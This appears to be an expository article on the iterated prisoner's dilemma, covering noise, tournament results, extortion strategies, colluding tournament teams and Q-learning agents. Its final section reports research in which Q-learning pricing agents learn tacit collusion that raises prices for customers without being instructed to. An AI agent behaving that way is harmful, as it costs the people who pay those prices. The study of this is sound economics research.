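| Two players using | Points the pair loses after one accident | Long-run average for each player with 1% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 1 a round until another error | 2.25 |
| Grim trigger | 1 in each of two rounds, then 4 a round for ever | 1.03 |
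| Generous tit for tat (q = 1/3) | 3 on average | 2.97 |
| Contrite tit for tat | 2 | 2.98 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5 | 2.95 |

Which of the three repairs does best depends mainly on who else is playing. Their scores differ by only a few hundredths of a point when each plays its own kind, but by far more against other partners.

### Which strategies take over a population

In 1992, the mathematician Karl Sigmund and his former student Martin Nowak studied this with simulated evolution. They started with random mixtures of strategies that responded only to the partner's last move, each with its own probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and after the partner defected. Strategies that scored well became more common. Those close to always defect spread first, by exploiting strategies that cooperated indiscriminately. Tit for tat then displaced the defectors, and generous tit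 for tat displaced tit for tat. Discover magazine's summary was that nice strategies needed help from less nice ones, which then disappeared.

The payoffs show why generosity had to come after tit for tat. In long matches with 1% noise, tit for tat players outscore permanent defectors once they make up about 1% of the population. Generous players need to make up about 36%, because they keep giving points away to defectors. Once tit for tat has taken over, its players average 2.25 points with one another, while a lone generous newcomer averages 2.92 against them because it ends cycles of retaliation that they cannot end themselves.

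Nowak and Sigmund's next paper, *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), reported larger simulations of probabilistic strategies, with mutation as well as selection. The strategies could now respond to their own last move as well as the partner's. Win-stay, lose-shift, which depends on both moves, was unexpectedly successful. The 1992 simulations could not have included it, so generous tit for tat's success there depended partly on which strategies the design allowed.

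Win-stay, lose-shift also keeps unconditional cooperators from spreading by chance and leaving the population open to defectors, which generous tit for tat can't do. When a win-stay, lose-shift player accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 5 points, so it keeps defecting until another error stops it. In the long run it averages about 4 points a round, while the cooperator averages about 1.5.

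With Axelrod's payoffs, however, pure win-stay, lose-shift is not quite secure against defectors. At 1% noise, a player that always defects averages 2.985 points against it, slightly more than the 2.951 that two win-stay, lose-shift players average together. If they return to cooperation after mutual defection only nine times in ten, the defector's average falls to 2.88, while theirs remains about 2.94.

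### Axelrod's second field with noise

In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared three ways of handling accidental moves, using tournaments, a simulation in which successful strategies became more common, and theoretical analysis. For the tournaments, they added noise to the field from Axelrod's second contest. Generous tit for tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had, contrite tit for tat was even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Win-stay, lose-shift and a generous version of it both did poorly.

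The traces above suggest why adaptation mattered. Most entrants in Axelrod's second tournament had no special way to recover from accidents. A generous player can end a feud whichever side started it, but a contrite player facing plain tit for tat can end only the feuds its own errors caused. When both players are contrite, each accident leads to only one retaliation, so generosity adds only the risk of exploitation.

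Win-stay, lose-shift faced different partners in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, which may explain why it did better there. Against persistent defectors, it scores half a point less per round than tit for tat. In an evolving population, these defectors may nearly die out before win-stay, lose-shift becomes common, but in a fixed tournament they remain throughout. In *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, a review of the simulations that followed Axelrod's work, Brembs (1996) concluded that changing any of the game's many parameters changes the outcome. The evidence that plain tit for tat needs repair is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular repair.

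In their 2025 reconstruction of the second tournament, Knight and colleagues also ran the original programs with 1% noise, or about three errors in a match of average length (151 rounds). The average cooperation rate fell from 0.75 to 0.65. Tit for tat dropped from first place to 28th, and the top three places went to programs that had originally finished 47th, 43rd and 36th. Otto Borufsen's entry, which had extra rules for ending feuds, stayed in the top ten.

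The winner cooperated in 61% of its moves, slightly less than the average program, while tit for tat cooperated in 70%. Knight and colleagues conclude that cooperating slightly less than the field is a good predictor of success under noise. But a program would not necessarily improve by defecting more, because its cooperation rate depends partly on how its partners behave. A program that quickly resumes cooperating with cooperators but gives up on defectors could have the same rate as one that defects at random.

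Still, forgiveness alone was not enough to do well in this field. Danny Champion's entry, which came second in Axelrod's tournament, fell to 44th. After round 25 it never retaliated against partners that had cooperated at least 60% of the time, so it let many defections pass. According to Axelrod, grim trigger finished 52nd in the original contest, the worst of the 39 nice entries. The program with that rank rose to 40th when Knight and colleagues added noise. Permanent punishment still did worse than average, but it fell less far behind the other programs once their cooperation had also started to break down.

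Knight and colleagues caution that the test is somewhat unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would probably have added error correction if the rules had included noise. Their rerun also used only the original programs, so it does not contradict Wu and Axelrod's finding that a generous strategy does well when added to them.

### How noise wears away the opening move

Noise disrupts cooperation and also weakens the influence of the opening move. When both strategies remember only one round, noise allows any of the four possible results of a round to follow any other. After enough rounds, the opening move no longer affects the chance of each result, which depends only on the response rules and the error rate.

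If two tit for tat players both open with defection instead of cooperation, each loses 2x points in round *t*, where x is again (1 − 2ε)ᵗ. At 1% noise, that is 1.96 points in round one, 1.63 in round 10, 0.27 in round 100 and 0.04 in round 200. Over an endless match, each player loses only 98 points in total, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero as the match gets longer.

The next table compares pairs that open with cooperation and pairs that open with defection, again with 1% noise. It gives each player's average points per round over the whole match.

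| Rounds | Tit for tat, both cooperate first | Tit for tat, both defect first | Generous, both cooperate first | Generous, both defect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.94 | 1.15 | 2.98 | 2.52 |
| 100 | 2.62 | 1.77 | 2.97 | 2.92 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.19 | 2.97 | 2.97 |

In a thousand-round match, opening with cooperation adds 0.10 points a round for tit for tat players and less than 0.01 for generous ones. Overlooking a third of defections adds about 0.7 points a round, however the match opened. Over this many rounds, scores depend mainly on whether the players return to cooperation after a defection, because accidents keep causing new defections.

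With some response rules, the opening matters little even without noise. Two win-stay, lose-shift players that both open with defection earn 1 point each in the first round, then both cooperate from round two. Each finishes a ten-round match with 28 points, compared with 30 if they had cooperated from the start. Two tit for tat players that both open with defection finish with 10 points each.

The opening still matters a great deal in short matches. With 1% noise, about 82% of ten-round matches contain no errors, so the pattern set by the first moves lasts for the whole match. Over ten rounds, tit for tat players gain 1.79 points a round by opening with cooperation, and generosity then adds only 0.03.

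The effect of rare errors therefore depends on how long the game is likely to last. *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (Geritz 2011), a set of lecture notes, analyses two tit for tat players in a game with both a chance of error and a continuation probability, δ. If δ is fixed and errors are rare enough, the players cooperate most of the time, because the game usually ends before an error happens. The long-run average of 2.25 applies only when the game lasts long enough for many errors to occur. At 1% noise and δ = 0.9, two tit for tat players who open with cooperation can expect about 2.90 points a round, and two who open with defection about 1.24. At δ = 0.99, which means a hundred rounds on average, the figures are 2.53 and 1.87.

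## Tournaments with hundreds of strategies

Most of the programs in Axelrod's second tournament were nice, which favoured any entry that opened with cooperation. Later tournaments were much larger and included many programs written to exploit cooperators, such as those that always defect or test a partner with an early defection. When matches are long, the highest scorers in these tournaments still open with cooperation, but they respond differently from tit for tat.

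### 195 strategies in 45,600 tournaments

*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) reports the largest collection of results. It used 195 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library. For each trial, a computer randomly picked between 3 and 195 of the strategies, a match length of 1 to 200 rounds, an error rate (noise), and a chance that each round would be the last. The chosen strategies played four tournaments: one with a fixed match length and no noise, one with noise, one with an uncertain match length, and one with both noise and an uncertain match length. About 11,400 trials produced 45,600 tournaments.

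For the main analysis, Glynatsi and colleagues kept only tournaments with error rates and ending chances of at most 10%. At higher error rates, programs often make the opposite of their intended moves. These limits left 1,150 tournaments with noise, 1,134 with uncertain length and 117 with both.

No strategy did well in all four settings, so the researchers looked for behaviours associated with finishing near the top. They scaled each rank so that 0 means first place and 1 means last. A negative correlation in the table therefore means strategies showing more of a behaviour tended to finish higher.

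| How often a strategy cooperated | Fixed length, no noise | Fixed length, noise | Uncertain length, no noise | Uncertain length, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | −0.32 | 0.30 | −0.06 | 0.60 |
| After mutual cooperation | −0.50 | −0.21 | −0.34 | 0.09 |
| After only the partner defected | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| After mutual defection | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

The second row comes closest to measuring niceness, since a nice player never breaks off mutual cooperation unless its partner has defected earlier. Maintaining mutual cooperation went with a better rank in three of the four settings, though less strongly with noise. Cooperating more overall went with a better rank in matches of fixed length without noise, but with a worse rank when there was noise. One likely reason is that accidental defections provoke lasting retaliation, and a player loses points by cooperating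 with partners that have stopped cooperating.

These correlations do not isolate the opening move. They leave out how often each strategy cooperated in round one, although the software recorded it. In the one example set of results printed in the paper, the top five strategies cooperated in every opening round.

Match length affects the opening more directly. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), an earlier analysis of the same kind of data, included tournaments where the chance of a match ending after each round ranged from 0 to 1. Across these tournaments, always defect had the second-best median rank of all 195 strategies. In about half of them, a match was more likely to stop than to continue after each round, and with these payoffs cooperation isn't worthwhile in such short games, even under grim trigger's threat. In tournaments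 where the ending chance was at most 10%, always defect dropped out of the top 15 and grim trigger entered the top ten.

When matches were both noisy and uncertain in length, two programs that open with defection, Prober 3 and Hard Prober, came third and fifth. Prober 3 defects in round one and cooperates in round two. If its partner also cooperates in round two, Prober 3 defects for the rest of the match. Otherwise it plays tit for tat. This result comes from only 117 tournaments, but it is the clearest case in these data of a defecting opening ranking near the top when matches usually last ten rounds or more.

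### Five revised rules

Glynatsi and colleagues used their results to revise the advice that Axelrod had drawn from his tournaments.

| Axelrod's advice | Revised advice |
|---|---|
| Do not be envious | Be a little envious |
| Be nice | Be nice when there is no noise or matches are long |
| Reciprocate both cooperation and defection | Retaliate readily in short matches and be generous in noisy ones |
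| Do not be too clever | Be clever |
| (No equivalent) | Adapt to the environment, including the other strategies |

"Envious" here means trying to earn more than the partner. "Adapt" mainly means that a strategy should cooperate about as often as the average player in its tournament, as most winners did.

The advice on generosity rests largely on the winning strategies, which in noisy tournaments tended to cooperate about half the time after a partner had exploited them. Across all strategies, however, those that cooperated more often in that situation finished lower, with or without noise. These findings can both be true if moderate forgiveness wins but many strategies in the field forgive far too much and lose.

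All five rules are also advice for improving a strategy's rank, which is different from raising the joint payoff. In the noisy tournaments, a tournament's average cooperation rate correlated with the strategies' scores (0.58) but not with their ranks. When everyone cooperates more, everyone tends to earn more, but rank depends only on how a strategy scores relative to the others. An envious player can even improve its rank while reducing the joint payoff, because the partner it exploits loses more than it gains.

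### How the trained strategies came to cooperate first

Ten of the top 15 strategies in the fixed-length tournaments without noise came from *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017). The researchers used a computer to search for rules that scored well against more than 170 other strategies, instead of writing the rules by hand.

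Their most successful program is a lookup table called EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2. It chooses each move from the partner's first two moves, the partner's last two moves and its own last two. Each of these six moves was either cooperation or defection, so the table needs 64 entries, one for each combination.

An evolutionary algorithm filled in the entries. By default, each generation had 40 candidate tables. The algorithm played every candidate against all the training opponents many times, kept the ten with the best scores, and made new candidates by combining tables and randomly changing entries. It repeated this for 500 generations. A candidate's score was its own average payoff, so its partner's payoff, niceness and winning matches did not count.

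Harper and colleagues ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with 200 rounds per match. Trained programs took the top 11 places. The three best never defected first, so they always opened with cooperation. They kept cooperating with strong partners and quickly retaliated against weaker ones that defected. With 5% noise, the three best programs also opened with cooperation.

Lookup tables that included a partner's first moves generally did better than those that did not. Harper and colleagues conclude that "first impressions matter". A partner's opening remains useful evidence about its rule long after the first round, and defecting first may lead a trained opponent to treat a program differently for the whole match. To test the effect of the opening itself, they suggest forcing every strategy to defect in round one, but they left this experiment for later work.

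In the example tournament that Glynatsi and colleagues print, the lookup table defected after 16% of the rounds in which both players had cooperated. It never defects first, so its partners in those matches must already have defected. Overall, it defected while its partner cooperated in 19% of rounds, and the reverse happened in 7%. Those shares work out to an average of 2.97 points a round for the lookup table and 2.35 for its partners. Their joint payoff was about 5.3 out of a possible 6, the highest among that tournament's top five.

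Training did not always favour forgiveness. When Harper and colleagues restricted the table to the last round of play, the search produced grim trigger. When they allowed probabilities instead of fixed moves, it produced a rule that always cooperates after mutual cooperation, cooperates about half the time after only its partner defected, and never cooperates after only it defected. That rule scored well, though below the best programs with longer memories.

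Ranking the same tournament by matches won gives almost the opposite result. Always defect won about 162 of its 175 matches on average, while the top-scoring lookup table won 48 and tit for tat won none. None of the 15 highest scorers was among the 15 programs with the most wins.

### The field of 272

Knight and colleagues also added all 209 of their extra programs to Axelrod's second field at once, making 272 in total. The lookup table came first, with 2.802 points a round, and 11 of the top 16 programs were trained. The trained programs had an advantage in this field because their training partners came from the same library as the extra programs. The best of the original entries was Otto Borufsen's, in 16th place with 2.735 points.

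Players cooperated in 62.6% of their moves, compared with 75% in the reconstruction of Axelrod's field. The top programs cooperated strongly with each other but not with lower-ranked ones, and Knight and colleagues attribute part of their success to exploiting weak opponents. Each of the top 16 still cooperated in at least 70% of its moves, which is above the tournament's average, so the advice to match the field's average cooperation rate fits these results only loosely.

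Tit for tat finished 57th, and Omega tit for tat finished third. Both open the same way, and Omega plays tit for tat by default, so the gap is due to two rules that Omega adds, not to the opening. After three successive changes in its partner's moves, Omega cooperates twice to end a possible cycle of alternating defections. It also keeps a running measure of how erratic its partner is and defects permanently once that measure reaches 8.

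The same field allows a comparison with the grim trigger program from Axelrod's second tournament.

| Place among 272 programs | No noise | 1% noise | 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 57 | 70 | 69 |
| Grim trigger (original entry) | 83 | 111 | 119 |
| Borufsen's entry | 16 | 25 | 21 |
| Best original entry | 16 | 5 | 3 |

Grim trigger trailed tit for tat by 26 places without noise and by 50 with 5% noise. Both open with cooperation, so the gap comes from how they respond to the other player's moves. The entries from Axelrod's field that ranked highest in the noisy versions had also been among the top three when Knight and colleagues added noise to that field alone.

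### One response rule with two openings

Tit for tat and suspicious tit for tat differ only in their first move, so comparing their ranks in the same tournament shows the effect of the opening. Wolfgang Slany and Wolfgang Kienreich, who designed Omega tit for tat, published such ranks in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their tournaments had far fewer strategies than the library's, and each match lasted 200 rounds.

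| Field | Tit for tat | Suspicious tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| 9 standard programs | 3rd, 5,180 points | 7th, 4,018 points |
| 16 programs, half of them permanent defectors | 3rd, 6,577 points | 11th, 5,415 points |
| 16 programs, half of them random | 3rd, 8,338 points | 9th, 7,192 points |

Cooperating first raised the score by more than 1,100 points in all three fields. Filling half the field with permanent defectors left the gap at 1,162 points, because opening with cooperation loses only one point against each of them.

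Almost all of the gap between tit for tat and suspicious tit for tat comes from two kinds of match. Against grim trigger, tit for tat earns 600 points and suspicious tit for tat earns 203. Against its own copy, tit for tat earns 600 and suspicious tit for tat earns 200. The printed totals are consistent with counting the match against a copy twice, and these matches would then account for about 1,200 points of the gap. As in ten-round matches, the suspicious opening gains only a point or two against always defect and against very forgiving partners.

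Without matches between copies, cooperating first would have added only about 400 points, nearly all from matches against grim trigger. The benefit of cooperating first therefore depends on whether the tournament includes programs that never cooperate again after a defection, and on how often programs with the same response rule play each other.

How well an opening defection does also depends on whether the partner can restore cooperation. Omega tit for tat takes five rounds to do this with suspicious tit for tat, and suspicious tit for tat still earns 600 points. A program called Gradual restores cooperation faster. It answers a partner's first defection with one defection and two cooperative moves, and punishes later defections for longer. Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments* gives Gradual's score against suspicious tit for tat as 2,996 points over 1,000 rounds, four fewer than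 for unbroken cooperation. Tit for tat would have earned 2,500.

Grim trigger came second in all three of Slany and Kienreich's fields, ahead of tit for tat, although it finished behind tit for tat among the 272. In the field of nine, the payoffs suggest that permanent retaliation improved grim trigger's rank by exploiting two programs that keep cooperating with a defector. One plays at random. The other does the opposite of its partner's last move, so it cooperates after each defection, and grim trigger earns 5 points a round from it after a few moves. Tit for tat averages 2.25 against either program.

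### Extortion

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player who remembers only one round can impose a fixed relation between the two players' long-run payoffs. These rules are called zero-determinant strategies, and the best-known of them are extortionate. If an extortioner averages *x* points a round and its partner averages *y*, an extortion factor of 3 means that

x − 1 = 3(y − 1).

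The 1 is the payoff from mutual defection. Whatever the partner does, the extortioner's gain above that payoff is three times the partner's, so the partner can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's by three times as much.

One rule that achieves this cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only the partner defected, 7/26 after only the extortioner defected and 0 after mutual defection. To see why it works, let *a*, *b* and *c* be the shares of rounds with mutual cooperation, with only the partner defecting and with only the extortioner defecting. Over a long match, the extortioner must switch from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back. This gives

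(2/13)a + (1/2)b = (7/26)c, or 4a + 13b = 7c.

Subtracting three times the partner's gain from the extortioner's gain gives −4 for mutual cooperation, −13 when only the partner defects, 7 when only the extortioner defects and 0 for mutual defection. The average over the match is −4a − 13b + 7c, which is zero by the previous equation, so the relation holds against any partner.

Against a partner that always cooperates, *b* is zero and there is no mutual defection, so the extortioner cooperates in 7/11 of rounds and defects in 4/11. It averages 41/11 points (about 3.73), and its partner averages 21/11 (about 1.91). Their joint payoff of 5.64 is close to the maximum of 6, but the extortioner gets about two thirds of it.

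Two extortioners do much worse. Each player's gain above 1 would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. They eventually defect together, and neither ever cooperates after mutual defection. The same happens against tit for tat, whose long-run average always equals its partner's. An extortioner can finish a few points ahead of tit for tat in total, but both average about 1 point a round. None of these long-run averages depends on the opening moves.

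Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin tested these strategies in a 2012 tournament of 19 strategies. Extort-2 had an extortion factor of 2. ZDGTFT-2 is based on the same mathematics but has the opposite purpose. Its average score falls below 3 points by twice as much as its partner's does, so it bears the larger share of any loss from failed cooperation. Axelrod-Python lists where both strategies ranked.

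| Strategy | Rank by average score | Rank by matches won |
|---|---|---|
| ZDGTFT-2 | 1 | 16 |
| Generous tit for tat | 2 | 18 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 7 | 13 |
| Grim trigger | 10 | 11 |
| Extort-2 | 18 | 2 |

Extortion won many matches but scored poorly. In Harper and colleagues' larger tournament, Extort-2 won about 146 of its 175 matches, yet its score did not put it in the top 15. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that such strategies fail because they try to exploit every partner and cannot return to mutual cooperation with strong ones. The trained programs exploit partners more selectively.

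The Stewart and Plotkin field also included several programs that opened with defection. The paper does not define every strategy clearly, so the library's programmers had to infer some of the rules. On their reading, Hard Prober, Prober 2, Hard Majority, Prober and Prober 3 defected first, and they finished 5th, 9th, 13th, 15th and 17th on score. Most of these programs finished in the lower half, but a defecting opening did not rule out a good result. The programs also differed in how they responded to opponents, so their ranks do not measure the effect of the opening alone.

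When Knight and colleagues added Stewart and Plotkin's strategies to those from Axelrod's second tournament, ZDGTFT-2 came first, Borufsen's entry second, generous tit for tat third and tit for tat fourth. Players cooperated in about 73% of moves, and this largely cooperative field again suited tit for tat.

### Teams that recognised each other

In 2004 and 2005, Graham Kendall, Paul Darwen and Xin Yao organised new contests modelled on Axelrod's. The rules allowed programs to work together, and a team from the University of Southampton took the top three places in the main 2004 event. Its programs recognised each other and colluded to raise the score of a chosen member. Glynatsi and Knight report that the team entered 60 of the 233 programs, whereas Slany and Kienreich, who entered a rival team, report 112 of 223 and say they are unsure whether all 112 colluded.

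Slany and Kienreich describe their own team in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. It had one "Godfather" and up to 20 "Hitmen". In round one, the Godfather cooperated and a Hitman defected. The Godfather used its next two moves to encode the number of rounds until the next identity check, while the Hitman cooperated. If both followed the pattern, the Godfather defected and the Hitman kept cooperating until the next check, when they exchanged signals again. Against any other opponent, a Hitman soon switched to permanent defection and the Godfather played Omega tit for tat.

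In a 200-round match, ignoring the rounds spent on signals, a Godfather earns about 1,000 points from a Hitman instead of the 600 it would earn from mutual cooperation. With 20 Hitmen, it gains about 8,000 extra points. An outsider earns about 200 points from each Hitman instead of the 600 it would have earned if they had cooperated with each other, so it loses about 8,000. The team therefore widens the gap between its Godfather and the outsider by about 16,000 points, half of it by lowering the outsider's score.

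A Godfather and a Hitman together earn 5 points a round, and a Hitman and an outsider earn 2, compared with 6 for two players who both cooperate. The Godfather still won the main event in 2005, in a field of 192, with the help of 20 Hitmen.

The Godfather's cooperative opening identified it to its teammates and avoided provoking outsiders such as grim trigger. Although the program was built to exploit its teammates, it did better by cooperating first with outsiders.

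Teams also affected which other strategies scored well. Grim trigger finished fourth in the main 2004 event, behind the three Southampton programs and seven points ahead of Omega tit for tat. Slany and Kienreich suggest that it benefited from the many team members that always defected against outsiders, because it defected against them from the second round on, while Omega kept trying to restore cooperation. Grim trigger had also played 0.92% more games, and they estimate that Omega would have finished ahead if both had played the same number.

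The 2005 contest had a separate event for individual programs, with 50 entries. APavlov won, and Omega tit for tat came second, 1.2% behind. Slany and Kienreich noticed that two low-scoring programs had begun cooperating unconditionally with both leaders after a certain pattern of early moves. They first suspected a hidden team but later concluded that the leaders' attempts to restore cooperation had probably triggered this behaviour by accident. They also proved that no general procedure can tell from their source code whether two programs are colluding, even under a simplified definition of collusion.

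## Q-learning agents that start by defecting

The tournament programs, including the trained ones, kept the same response rule throughout a match. A Q-learning agent revises its rule after every round. Two Q-learning agents can both defect for many rounds from the start and still end up cooperating.

### A table of estimated values

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989 to let an agent learn from rewards without knowing how its surroundings work. The agent keeps a table with a row for each situation, or state, and a column for each move. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a memory of one round, the states are the four possible results of the previous round, so the table has eight entries. Each entry, or Q-value, estimates the total payoff from making that move in that state and choosing the best moves afterwards. Later payoffs count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.6,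 a point in the next round counts as 0.6 of a point now, as it would if the game had a 0.6 probability of continuing.

After each round, the agent changes the entry for the state it was in and the move it made:

new value = old value + α × (payoff + γ × best value in the next state − old value)

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose α is 0.1, both players have just defected, and the entry for defecting again is 6.5, the higher of the two in its row. Both defect again and earn 2 points each. The next state is still mutual defection, with a best value of 6.5, so this round gives a value of 2 + 0.6 × 6.5 = 5.9. The entry moves a tenth of the way from 6.5 to 5.9, which makes it 6.44.

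An agent that always picked the move with the higher value in its table might never learn that the other move was better. Most versions therefore include exploration, in which the agent tries the lower-valued move with a small probability ε. Designers often reduce ε over time.

The opening move depends on the starting values and on the starting state, since the designer has to supply an imaginary previous round.

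### Why two learners often end in mutual defection

*Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1996), by Sandholm and Crites, is an early study of Q-learning in this game. They considered the method well suited to an unknown opponent because it needs no model of the opponent and can learn during play. But the task is much harder when the opponent is also learning. A single Q-learner in a stable environment finds the best policy under suitable conditions. Two learners have no such guarantee, because each one's behaviour changes while the other is estimating the value of its own moves.

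Early exploration also favours defection. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, exploiting a cooperator might earn 3.8 points, mutual cooperation 3.6, mutual defection 2 and cooperating alone 1.8. A partner exploring at random cooperates half the time, regardless of earlier moves. Against that partner, defecting averages 2.9 points and cooperating averages 2.7, so a learner comes to favour defection in every state.

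Once both agents defect, they get little experience that would lead them to stop. An agent that tries cooperation alone gets 1.8 instead of 2. Both must try it in the same round to discover the 3.6 that each gets from mutual cooperation, and if each explores independently in 1% of rounds, that happens about once in 10,000 rounds. Starting the Q-tables at zero can make defection even harder to escape, because the first defection raises its own entry above zero, and without exploration the agent never tries anything else in that state.

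### From always defect to win-stay, lose-shift

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that a pair of agents can still leave mutual defection without outside help. Their agents start with Q-tables that favour defection in every state, and they begin as if both had defected in a previous round. In the basic version, they never explore. They eventually cooperate because their starting values are optimistic, meaning higher than the payoffs the moves actually lead to.

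The payoffs above are the ones Bertrand and colleagues use in their simulations, with γ = 0.6 and α = 0.1. Permanent mutual defection is then worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5, and permanent mutual cooperation is worth 3.6/(1 − 0.6) = 9. The theorem requires the starting value of cooperating after mutual defection to lie between 5 and 6.5. The value of cooperating after mutual cooperation must lie between 6.5 and 9, and it must exceed the value of defecting after mutual defection. These starting values meet the conditions:

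| Previous round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 6 | 6.5 |
| Both cooperated | 7 | 7.5 |

The other two states never arise, because both agents use the same table and so always make the same move. Defection also has the higher value in those states. Applying the formula round by round gives the following.

| Round | Previous round | Both agents' move | Points each | Entry that changes |
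|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both defected | Defect | 2 | Defecting after mutual defection, 6.50 to 6.44 |
| 10 | Both defected | Defect | 2 | The same entry, 6.039 to 5.997 |
| 11 | Both defected | Cooperate | 3.6 | Cooperating after mutual defection, 6.00 to 6.21 |
| 12 | Both cooperated | Defect | 2 | Defecting after mutual cooperation, 7.50 to 7.32 |
| 18 | Both cooperated | Defect | 2 | The same entry, 7.05 to 6.94 |
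| 19 | Both defected | Cooperate | 3.6 | Cooperating after mutual defection, 6.67 to 6.78 |
| 20 | Both cooperated | Cooperate | 3.6 | Cooperating after mutual cooperation, 7.00 to 7.08 |

For ten rounds the agents play always defect. Each round moves the estimated value of defecting closer to its true value of 5, while the estimate for the untried alternative stays at 6. In round 11 the estimate for defecting falls below 6, and both agents cooperate.

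They now follow a rule called lose-shift, under which they cooperate after mutual defection and defect in every other state. They therefore alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Each time they defect after mutual cooperation, the value of doing so falls toward 6.5. In round 18 it drops below 7, the value of continuing to cooperate.

That completes win-stay, lose-shift, the rule that restored cooperation within two rounds of an accidental defection in the earlier simulations. From round 19 on, both agents always cooperate. The Q-value of cooperating rises towards 9, and no other entry in the Q-table can overtake it.

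The delay lowers each agent's score by 22.4 points, because the pair defected in 14 of the first 18 rounds. This loss hardly matters over thousands of rounds, but in a ten-round match these agents would never have cooperated. A learning rate of 0.01 would make each stage about ten times as long.

Both agents opened with defection, and their initial response rule was to defect whatever happened, so neither a cooperative opening nor a reciprocating partner started the cooperation. Unlike a fixed program that always defects, they had tables in which an untried move had a higher value than defection turned out to have.

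### How much the proof depends on its assumptions

Self-play, in which an agent plays against a copy of itself, is the most restrictive assumption. Because the agents share a table, they switch to cooperation in the same round. With separate tables, one might switch first and earn 1.8 for it. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that their proof needs self-play. They cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which separate learners still cooperated most of the time, although they kept moving between strategies.

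In the basic version, neither agent ever exploits the other. The payoffs 3.8 and 1.8 never occur in the trace, which would be the same if exploiting a cooperator yielded 5. The result shows that two copies moving in step can find the better of two joint outcomes, but not that they can keep cooperating when exploiting the other would yield more.

A second theorem deals with that by allowing exploration, so that one agent sometimes defects while the other cooperates. If the learning and exploration rates are small enough, the agents still reach win-stay, lose-shift or lose-shift with high probability. Lose-shift is a weaker success because a pair using it cooperates only every other round and averages 2.8 points.

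When agents explore, win-stay, lose-shift must also remain worthwhile after an agent has tried defecting against it. A lone defection gains the defector T − R immediately, but both players defect in the next round, so the defector loses R − P before cooperation resumes. The rule is therefore stable only if γ is greater than (T − R)/(R − P). Here that ratio is 0.2/1.6, or 0.125, well below 0.6. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the ratio is 1, and γ is always less than 1. The second theorem therefore does not cover the standard tournament game, where pure win-stay, lose-shift was also slightly vulnerable to permanent defectors.

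Bertrand and colleagues tested the two rates with 100 runs of 2,000 rounds for each combination. Lower rates made cooperation more likely, as the theorem predicts. With an exploration rate of 0.2, the agents never learned to cooperate.

This kind of learning cannot settle on tit for tat. With a one-round memory, the only symmetric rules that can be stable are always defect, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. An agent that learned accurate values would forgive a tit for tat partner's single defection, because forgiving scores higher than copying the defection, as it did in the ten-round matches.

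### Other starting values

The agents reach lasting cooperation only if two initial values in the Q-table are high enough. If the value of cooperating after mutual defection starts below 5, the value of defecting never falls far enough to reach it, and both agents defect for ever. If it starts high enough but the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation starts below 6.5, the agents stop at lose-shift and alternate for ever between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

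Overly optimistic initial values can also disrupt cooperation. If the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation starts above 9, it falls once the agents begin to cooperate steadily and can drop below the value of defecting. In the simulations Bertrand and colleagues plot, violating any one of the conditions kept the agents from reaching win-stay, lose-shift.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the agents first learn the exact values of playing against a random partner. In every state, defecting is then worth 2.9/0.4 = 7.25 and cooperating is worth 7.05, which is above the limit of 6.5 for cooperating after mutual defection. If the agents then play each other without exploring, the update formula still leads them to win-stay, lose-shift in nine rounds. The agents learn to defect from random play, but the values they learn are too high for a partner that always defects.

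Bertrand and colleagues used random play in this way for deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. A designer can't easily set a network's starting values, because they result from thousands of random connection weights. The researchers first trained the network against a random opponent, which taught it to defect, and then against itself while exploration fell from 50% to 1%. In five runs, the networks reached win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 training steps. These experiments show that agents can move from defection to cooperation without a table or hand-picked starting values, though the experiments still relied on self-play.

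### When the agents' gain is somebody else's loss

Joint payoff counts only what the players earn. Two competing sellers face something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which keeping the price high is cooperation and undercutting the rival is defection. If both cooperate, they earn more and their customers pay higher prices. Economists call this collusion, and competition authorities try to prevent it.

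The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), where Q-learning agents set prices in a simulated market. Each agent chose from 15 prices and remembered the previous round's prices, so its table had 225 states and 3,375 entries. The table's starting values were based on rivals pricing at random. The agents could not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to collude. They began by pricing at random and explored less over time.

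Calvano and colleagues measured profit on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit, earned in the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and 100% is what a monopolist would earn. Across a wide range of learning and exploration rates, two sellers reached between 70% and 90%. In the setting they studied most closely, the figure was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

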